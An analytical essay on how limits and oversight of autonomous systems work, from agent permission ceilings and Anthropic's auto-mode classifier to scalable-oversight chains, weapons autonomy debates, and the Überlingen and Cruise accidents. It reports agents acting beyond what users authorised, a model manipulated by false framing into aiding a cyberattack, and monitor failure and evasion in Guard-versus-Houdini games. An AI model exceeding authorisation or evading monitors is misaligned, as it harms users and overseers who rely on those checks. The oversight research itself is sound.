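A software agent has no equivalent of height above the ground. Its limits concern what people have allowed it to do, and some of these are simple enough to enforce exactly. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that a user fix a ceiling $B$, the set of all effects an agent may ever have under one grant of permission. Whenever software proposes a new level of authority, a monitor cuts it down to the part inside the ceiling:

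$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

For example, an agent that starts with permission to read files could earn permission to edit them if the ceiling includes editing. It couldn't earn permission to delete them, however good its record, unless the user issued a new grant. The monitor also suspends an agent that changes in a way the grant doesn't cover. But a ceiling that allows deletion doesn't prevent the agent from deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

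Burak Oktenli made a similar proposal for weapons in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli argues that American policy requires human judgement over the use of force but provides no mechanism to guarantee it.

Oktenli wants a mechanism that checks permission outside the AI model, at the point where the action takes effect, and preferably in hardware that the AI doesn't control. The essay's example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model's restraint didn't prevent the attack because it depended on what the model had been told. An outside check would still require a valid authorisation.

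Before a serious action, the system would hold for a fixed period and abort if no authorisation arrived. How much it could do alone would depend on the stakes. A drone could move or collect more sensor data without asking, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. The system would also refer more decisions to people when its inputs became less trustworthy. For each proposed action, it would either act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort.

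Oktenli's essay sets out requirements for a system but reports no test results. The hold suits a drone that can circle for a minute, but not an interceptor with seconds to fire. Tying autonomy to the stakes also requires a way to assess them. If the drone's own image software has to identify the building beside the target as a hospital, the outside check still depends on the AI.

### When the supervisor is another AI model

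When a limit depends on what someone meant, developers usually use a second AI model as the supervisor. Anthropic did this for its programming agent, Claude Code, because users approved nearly every action it asked about. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks riskier actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at length before deciding.

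Anthropic published these error rates in 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions, the second from 52 and the third from 1,000. In "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went further than its user had allowed. The second stage almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions.

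In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This ambiguity about what a user has agreed to doesn't arise with a braking formula.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers caught 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An independent evaluation,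 *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic reported, partly because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

A supervisor can also correct an action instead of blocking it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where AI workers issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. Before each irreversible action, an AI supervisor saw the run so far and could either let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could replace only one action per run, and it didn't know whether the run would fail.

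To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state beforehand and let the worker continue five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the worker's own. They measured the supervisor's contribution as the difference in success rates. They tested five supervisors on 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

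The five supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs. Their interventions raised the success rate on those runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, so they were better at recognising trouble than at fixing it. Four of them intervened needlessly in one to three of the 25 good runs, and the fifth did so in eight. These false alarms did no measurable harm on average, because the worker usually still finished the task.

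The workers made mistakes but weren't trying to deceive anyone. Canale and Soulis also selected failures that the workers rarely recovered from alone, so the results may not carry over to less predictable failures.

Speed is a more serious limitation for edge components. The two best supervisors wrote an average of about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (words or parts of words) at each checkpoint. At an illustrative 100 tokens a second, that would take 59 and 87 seconds. The simulated shop paused while they worked, but a radio network or a car would keep running. The three supervisors that wrote less also helped less, although not all of these differences were statistically reliable.

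Explaining failures afterwards was a different skill from preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, was among the best at diagnosing a failed run when told that the run had failed, but it was the weakest live supervisor. It tended to intervene early by making the worker read a document, and the worker could still repeat its mistake later.

### Chains of overseers

If the edge component is more capable than any supervisor people trust, people could try to build trust in stages. A weak but trusted model would supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this would work, using four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". In one game the Guard inspects a program for a hidden backdoor, and in another it judges a debate.

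They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins one time in eleven. They calculated that, for a target 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in a wargame about an AI trying to escape. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in the debate game, so the 51.7% is barely better than chance.

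Adding links makes each step easier, but every link has to succeed. In the model, if the task favours neither side, a single supervisor facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two links of 200 points, each link succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed 6% of the time. If the task instead gives each supervisor an advantage worth 400 points, a single link succeeds 50% of the time. Two links then succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together, while four succeed 85% of the time each and 52% together.

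A chain therefore helps only if supervising is easier than evading supervision, and even then it can have too many links. Checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it, which is why that backup works so well. Designers could look for tasks for AI supervisors where checking is similarly easy. Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated how chains would perform from those results. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

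### Faults that the supervisor shares

One objection to automatic supervision is that the supervisor may fail for the same reason as the machine it watches. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 actions and a monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the failures are independent, one action in 100,000 causes harm. If one error in ten has a cause that also makes the monitor miss it, such as fog on a shared camera, and the monitor still misses 1% of the rest, it misses 10.9% of errors overall. Harm then occurs about once in 9,200 actions, almost eleven times as often.

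A second copy of the same software does little about this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies share design faults, which are common in systems that learn from data, and that using different methods or sensors reduces the overlap. Simplicity also helps, because a stopping-distance formula is unlikely to fail in the same way as a neural network, while two language models trained on similar text may share many more faults.

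The monitor can also take uncertainty into account. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes work on a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided. After a Simplex redesign, the camera system that located the cars reported their positions correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so the cars could stop when their positions were unknown.

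### Harmless steps and false alarms

A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Oktenli points out that checking one action at a time can't detect harm that comes from the sequence.

For a car, the Simplex rule already solves the problem of small steps adding up. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover after the next step, so it allows small accelerations only until one would use up the last of the spare distance. It needs no record of earlier steps, because the car's current position and speed reflect their combined effect. Nobody has a similar measure for the combined effect of the meetings that the research leader's assistant declines.

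Running totals cover part of the gap. If a purchasing agent needs approval for orders of €50,000 or more, it could place eleven orders of €4,900 without asking, but a limit on weekly spending would catch the last one. A supervisor can also examine the whole history, as Canale and Soulis's supervisors did. Both methods require someone to know which total matters or what pattern to look for.

The rarer dangerous actions are, the larger the share of blocks that are false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then at Anthropic's error rates the classifier would block 83 dangerous actions out of every 100,000 actions, miss 17 and block about 400 harmless ones. Roughly five in six of its blocks would be mistakes.

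Whether an automatic supervisor's mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the software hands over to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. On a fighter aircraft, a false alarm can disorient the pilot or ruin the mission. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift, where it does little harm if the doors reopen when nobody is there. Lift designers should therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer people.

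### Who checks the supervisor

A supervisor can also break down or come under the control of the system it is meant to restrain. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if the backup or the monitor doesn't run correctly.

One remedy is to put the backup and the switch on a separate chip, as *S3A* (2012) does, to protect them from malware on the main processor. But separate hardware isn't enough by itself. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) argues that a veto isn't independent if the party it restrains can change the rule behind it. For example, a spending limit doesn't constrain an agent that can edit the file containing it.

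Engineers can also reduce how much they have to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance. While running, the system checks each plan the backup proposes and, if one fails, follows the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

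The monitor still has to be correct, but people can take as long as they need to prove that a short piece of code applies a stopping-distance formula properly. Nobody can yet prove that a language model will recognise every action its user didn't authorise. People can only measure how often it fails, which takes time. Anthropic's miss rate of 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Measuring it to within three percentage points would take about 600 cases, each requiring an agent to attempt something dangerous during real work.

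## The view that human correction often costs more than it saves

Sceptics argue that human review of a fast machine can do more harm than it prevents, because the reviewer delays the machine's good actions, spoils some of them and catches few of the bad ones. They therefore reject the other three views' assumption that human correction is worth having whenever it can arrive in time.

Most sceptics object only to a human veto on each action. Without that veto, people could still switch the machine off, withdraw its permissions or change its limits. A few writers come close to claiming that people don't need any power to correct the machine while it operates.

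### Losing while someone decides

Military writers often describe a fight as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. According to a 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed if a person has to decide. An opponent who lets a machine decide can complete many cycles in the same time.

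The essay begins with cyber defence, which it considers the easiest case to make for speed. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. It is projected to reach one minute by 2028. Holding a repair overnight for review used to take up a small part of the time before an attack, but can now take up most of it.

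AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published a similar argument about workload, in which AI would handle the 90% of cyber threats that follow known patterns and people would focus on the unusual 10%.

The same problem is more extreme in missile defence. Suppose a ship detects twelve missiles 60 seconds before they hit, and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach its target, which leaves the crew 45 seconds to make decisions. If each approval takes five seconds, the crew can approve nine interceptions, and three missiles get through even if every interceptor hits. Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) notes that the Patriot and Aegis systems have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

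Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, put it more bluntly in December 2023. People could supervise the AI, he said, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose" (U.S. Air Force, *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*).

An essay from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre draws a more limited conclusion. It expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop as the pace rises. A fighter crew would let AI develop a plan but could choose another or veto part of it. Headquarters staff, who have more time and colleagues, would often stay in the loop. The essay supports taking people out of the loop only in exceptional cases such as missile defence. Even then, the software would first have to pass extensive tests in simulation, and it would follow fixed rules and control the task for a limited time.

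Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, are more cautious still, although they write about hypersonic weapons. They want people to keep giving active consent except when there is almost no time left. They worry about "brittle" automation, which hides a growing problem until it fails suddenly. For example, an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller might hold its position by running its engine harder. An operator who sees only the position would notice nothing until the engine reached its limit. They recommend that the boat report how hard it is compensating, so that people can step in before then.

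Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, argue that human approval damages the system around it. Each late decision makes the next one more out of date. People under this pressure look for shortcuts. They may approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The ship's crew could approve all twelve interceptions at once in five seconds, but they would no longer be judging each target.

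Hill and Gerras quote an officer who used Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The officer spent 20 seconds on each target and described his contribution as a stamp of approval. Supporters of restriction, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), treat the same behaviour as a danger of fast autonomy. A review that only rubber-stamps decisions is worthless, but that could be a reason either to remove the reviewer or to slow the machine.

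### Overrides that make results worse

A correction can do harm by arriving late. Suppose a drone drifts two metres to the left of its path, and its own controller brings it back within a second. An operator who saw the drift orders it two metres to the right. If the order arrives three seconds later, the drone is already back on course, and the order pushes it two metres too far to the right.

Even an override that arrives in time can be wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, which is a small effect, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

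Giving people an AI tool usually helped them, but the AI might have done better alone. This is an average, and results differed greatly between tasks.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People did better alone | +0.46 |
| AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (might be chance) |

In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they scored 69%, so the people made the AI's results worse. When the same researchers tested the classification of bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

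Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, although this association might have other causes. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

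Both analyses are weaker evidence about people who supervise a machine than about people who take its advice. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. A supervisor instead lets the machine run and might intervene once in a thousand actions.

The US Air Force compared people with AI at military planning in autumn 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 97% of the best AI tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the plans that military staff wrote. But the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's usual training, and the company behind the best tool reformatted all the briefing data for it. The colonel in charge said none of the six tools was ready for operational use. The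 reported comparison also provides little evidence about overrides, because it didn't measure whether people made the AI's plans worse by correcting them.

A short calculation shows why the same reviewer can help one machine and harm another. Let $a$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, $r$ the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer puts right, and $s$ the share of right decisions that she spoils. Her effect on accuracy is

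$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of a machine's wrong decisions and spoils 1% of its right ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, she raises its accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. If it is right 99% of the time, she lowers it by about half a point. Her skill is the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer errors for her to catch and more right decisions for her to spoil.

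### What an average leaves out

This calculation counts every mistake equally. If an uncorrected error does harm $H$ and a spoiled decision does harm $C$, the reviewer is worth having when

$$(1-a)\,r\,H > a\,s\,C$$

If the machine is right 99% of the time, a human reviewer is worth having once an error is about twice as harmful as a spoiled decision. If it is right 99.99% of the time, she is still worth having when an error is more than 200 times as harmful. Shooting down an airliner is easily that much worse than missing a chance to destroy a drone, but it may not be that much worse than letting a missile hit the ship.

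Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that where rare errors have extremely serious consequences, it may be desirable to include people who can reduce the number of those errors, even if AI is more accurate on average. As with an approval gate, this helps only if the person catches the errors.

Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 drones each fly once a day, and each has its own pilot who makes a serious mistake on 1% of flights, so about ten drones go wrong each day. If all 1,000 instead run the same program, which misreads the conditions on one day in a hundred, the long-run average is still ten mistakes a day, but all 1,000 drones go wrong on the same day.

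Vetoing individual flights would be a slow way to prevent 1,000 mistakes by a fleet of drones. If the drones didn't all act at once, someone who could ground the whole fleet after the first 20 mistakes would prevent the other 980. This is a good argument for keeping people able to correct the system even where vetoing each act would be too slow.

An opponent can also deliberately make the machine fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that corrupted data, misleading inputs and electronic warfare can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. A machine's average accuracy in tests is a poor guide to its accuracy against someone who has studied how to fool it.

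### Responsibility without a veto

Many people want a human veto so that someone answers for the result. Sceptics reply that responsibility can rest on the decision to deploy the machine and on later audits of its work. The Cipher Brief essay draws a comparison with older weapons. Investigators look at the shooter when a rifle shot hits the wrong person, but they look at the coordinates and the people who chose them when a satellite-guided bomb hits a school. If nobody can check an AI system's targets as fast as it produces them, the essay places more responsibility on the system's developers and testers, the commanders who set its authority and the policymakers who approved it.

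This fits the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which doesn't require the responsible person to be acting at the time. It also fits parts of American policy. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 directive, people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 also keeps commanders responsible for following that law, whatever automated tool they use.

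Auditing works best when each mistake is small. Suppose 1,000 edge components each act once a minute, and one action in 10,000 is wrong. They make six mistakes an hour, so a daily audit finds 144 after they have happened. If each one wastes €10 of radio capacity, the loss is €1,440 and the engineers can fix the fault. But an audit is no substitute for stopping the machine when each mistake kills somebody, because 144 people would die before the audit found the fault.

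It is also unclear who would answer for a failure. In the 2024 interview with Breaking Defense, Kendall asked whether the weapon's user, its designer, its tester or someone in the chain of command should be responsible, and said this still needed discussion. Annett and Giordano warn that as machines gain autonomy, responsibility spreads across everyone involved in a system's life until nobody can say who is responsible for a particular act. A named person who signs for each deployment would reduce this problem, as Carey's map does.

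Moving responsibility to the decision to deploy makes sense only if people make that decision carefully, and the Pentagon is trying to speed it up too. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a Pentagon memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems allows ten days for the legal review of a weapon once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. Neither memo bases its argument for speed on the seconds available in an engagement. In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if its new rules on autonomous weapons shortened testing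 or reduced human judgement.

The law of war also requires care after an attack begins. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and a machine that reliably recognised civilian targets could break off the attack by itself. But a commander who learns of a mistake the machine hasn't detected needs a way to communicate with the machine to prevent the strike.

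### How far the sceptics go

The Cipher Brief essay supports the narrow claim but rejects full autonomy, because inadequately tested machines could make catastrophic errors that people can't undo. Where people review decisions in name only, the essay says they can either slow the system or narrow its task until they can properly review its decisions, or admit that the machine is deciding and design its controls accordingly. JAPCC's fighter crew also keeps a veto in most situations.

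Kendall's position is less clear. His remark about intervening and losing sounds like the stronger claim, but in 2024 he defended a policy of meaningful human control over force. In July 2026, after leaving office, he said people should let AI decide whom to kill once it makes that decision better than a person does. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports his conditions, which include testing the machine against specific rules and being confident that it is better. Those conditions make deployment a human decision, but they don't settle whether anyone could reverse it during a fight.

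Hill and Gerras come closest to the stronger claim. They think lethal AI that acts without human intervention is probably inevitable, and they doubt that human control is worth the risk it adds to a mission. But their evidence is about approvals during an engagement. A commander who recalls the whole force between engagements does not slow the fighting, so their argument gives no reason to remove that power.

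The tempo argument also applies to both sides. Kendall expects opponents to relax their constraints when a fight becomes difficult, and The Cipher Brief essay warns that they may remove people from the decision entirely. If each side drops its checks because it expects the other to, their machines may escalate a clash that neither government chose. The argument is therefore much stronger for shooting down an incoming missile than for striking back at whoever launched it. A crew has seconds to save the ship, but the decision to retaliate can usually wait for a person once the raid is over.

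## Whether limits set in advance hold when the unexpected happens

How far limits set in advance can replace live judgement depends on how much people can foresee. When something unforeseen happens, someone or something has to decide on the spot, and the system needs a rule for which layer prevails when two disagree. A mid-air collision in 2002 and a robotaxi accident in 2023 are useful evidence because investigators reconstructed both almost second by second.

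### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works without help from the ground.

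TCAS picks up signals from nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long remains until each one is at its closest. At that height it warns the pilots when 48 seconds remain. If the aircraft are still too close in height when 35 seconds remain, it issues a command. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

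*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, describes a control room that had lost most of its safeguards. The second controller had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the system, which left the remaining controller without his direct telephone lines or a visual conflict alert. The alert would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him while he moved between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus.

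The air traffic controller ordered the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision, but he had to do so at least 103 seconds before it to keep the aircraft properly separated.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend; his message takes almost 8 seconds |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down, just as TCAS commands it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
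| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | A Tupolev copilot points out the command to climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back, and its descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again |
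| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster, but it keeps descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard die |

Either layer alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. The accident therefore shows that crews needed a single rule about which layer to obey first, but not which layer the rule should favour.

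The rules in force that night didn't make clear whether pilots should follow air traffic control or TCAS when the two conflicted. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, let pilots use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command.

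The case for putting TCAS first is that the controller's information was late and incomplete. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and his first order took almost 8 seconds to say. Together these delays could use up 20 of the 35 seconds that TCAS allows. His screen couldn't show the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision, and that update showed the aircraft only 100 feet lower, which was within the radar's tolerance. The next update came eight seconds before the collision. He also got no automatic notice of TCAS's commands, so he depended on a radio message, which he missed.

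TCAS also gives both aircraft compatible commands, and only once the controller's separation has failed. Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. *Case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, from the pilot-training site Code7700, reports that ICAO now agrees.

TCAS, the edge component here, has very narrow authority. It overrides the controller only on whether an aircraft should go up or down, usually for less than a minute. It measures its height above the ground so that it doesn't command avoidance manoeuvres too low. When it announces that the conflict is over, the crew returns to the controller's instructions.

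TCAS had a gap even in this narrow task. It could reverse its commands if a crew did the opposite of what it had commanded, but only under preset conditions. One condition required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together did not meet the conditions, so TCAS kept issuing the Boeing a command to descend.

Engineers had foreseen this problem and developed a modification before the accident, but it was not yet in the aircraft. Eurocontrol calculated that the modified version would have reversed the commands, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

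### A robotaxi that pulled over

The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on its worst accident. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at almost 22 miles an hour. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, which reached her 0.78 seconds after she landed. The Cruise car braked only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h). Exponent judged that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

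The car stopped with the woman underneath it 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged the woman, who survived, about 20 feet (6 metres) before coming to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's engineers had programmed the software to respond differently to different kinds of collision. It registered a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. If it had registered a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

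Just before the impact, the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision software used to locate her. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, which made things worse.

The car's sensors recorded signs that something was wrong. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The traction control system activated 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered the response for a faulty vehicle, which stopped the car. The software never registered that a person was underneath.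 Without the mismatch, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while searching for a place to stop.

Remote staff had no real chance to prevent the dragging. The car sent a recording to Cruise's assistance team in Arizona within seconds, but according to notes from an internal interview, an operator there saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Even if someone had been watching live with a stop button, and had reacted in the 2.7 seconds that drivers take on average to retake control of a car, the car would already have been moving again for almost a second. Stopping it then would have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

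### What people did afterwards

Supporters of advance control expect people to inspect a machine's behaviour and revise its limits. By early afternoon on the day after the accident, Cruise's engineers had inspected the car's behaviour and told senior managers that it had moved forward and dragged the woman. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare "edge case".

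Outsiders who might have forced a revision didn't get a clear account. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. In those briefings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that they did not point out the dragging to the main regulators. The firm didn't find that they intended to mislead anyone. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, cautions that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

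California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the pullover. The state's utilities commission ordered the company to explain why it shouldn't be punished, and federal safety regulators opened an investigation that led to a recall. GM shut down the robotaxi service, and the Justice Department began an inquiry, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

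The two accidents therefore led to different kinds of correction. After Überlingen, investigators asked for a worldwide rule on which layer prevails. The action against Cruise applied to one company, and much of it concerned what the company had told officials. A rival with a similar pullover rule could learn from the published reports, but suspending Cruise's permit did not change that rival's software.

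### Why priority suited TCAS better than the car

Both edge components had fresher data than anyone at a distance, so fresher data alone can't justify putting the edge first. Their tasks were very different. TCAS has to predict the paths of a few aircraft from data such as distance, closing speed and altitude, then choose between climbing and descending. After a crash, a car has to work out what it hit, where that person or object is now, and whether moving would be safe. Cruise's designers had reduced all this to a severity level and a matching manoeuvre, so the side of the impact determined what the car did.

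TCAS could also measure whether its response was working. Fourteen seconds after the first command, the predicted gap was still too small, so TCAS issued a command for the Boeing to descend faster, without having to identify why the gap wasn't growing. This ability was still incomplete, because descending faster was the wrong response when the Tupolev was descending too. The Cruise car had no comparable measure of whether a pullover was going well. The closest was the wheel-speed check, which engineers had designed to find faults in the vehicle.

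The fallback manoeuvres also carried different risks. An unnecessary climb or descent usually does little harm if the air around the aircraft is clear. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car that stays in traffic may cause another crash. But that default was safe only if nobody was under the car. The car had got this wrong, and pulling over with a person underneath was about the worst thing it could do.

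Exponent says that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating, which a supporter of live judgement could cite. But that driver would have been in the car, and the people actually available were in Arizona. At Überlingen, the person exercising live judgement was working from an old picture and looking at another aircraft.

Cruise could also have set a limit that covered this accident without foreseeing that a woman would fly off another car's roof. When choosing a response to a crash, its software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person, so the car already had the information to follow a broader rule of staying still after hitting anyone until somebody had checked. This rule would have worked regardless of which side of the car she was on or what its map showed. In Baum and colleagues' scheme for oversight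 failures, the accident looks more like a failure of specification than of compliance.

Broad limits like this can cover events nobody has imagined, which makes them more robust than a long list of responses to particular events. They also disrupt ordinary operation more. A car that waits for a person after every knock from a traffic cone would block roads and add requests to the remote staff's queue. An aircraft can't use the rule at all. The Cruise accident is a good argument for simpler limits on machines that can safely stop, but it doesn't show that simple limits would be enough for machines that can't.

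### Measuring the unforeseen

Two accidents can show how preset limits fail but not how often. To settle the dispute for a particular system, people would need to know how many unforeseen situations it meets per operating hour, $u$, what share of them it recognises as unforeseen, $q$, and in what share of the recognised ones its default is safe, $s$. The system then handles at most

$$u\,(1 - qs)$$

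situations badly per hour. (The true figure may be lower, because a preset response will sometimes work by luck.)

Suppose that 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet one unforeseen situation per 1,000 hours, or ten a day across the fleet. If the cars recognise 90% of these situations and stop by default, and stopping is safe in 95% of those they recognise, the fleet may handle about 1.5 a day badly. Raising recognition to 99% cuts that to about 0.6. Making stopping perfectly safe while leaving recognition at 90% would cut it only to 1.0, so in this example improving recognition helps more than making the default safer.

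Injury records are a poor substitute for these measurements. Cruise described the October accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the true rate could plausibly range from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Injury records also leave out unforeseen situations that ended harmlessly.

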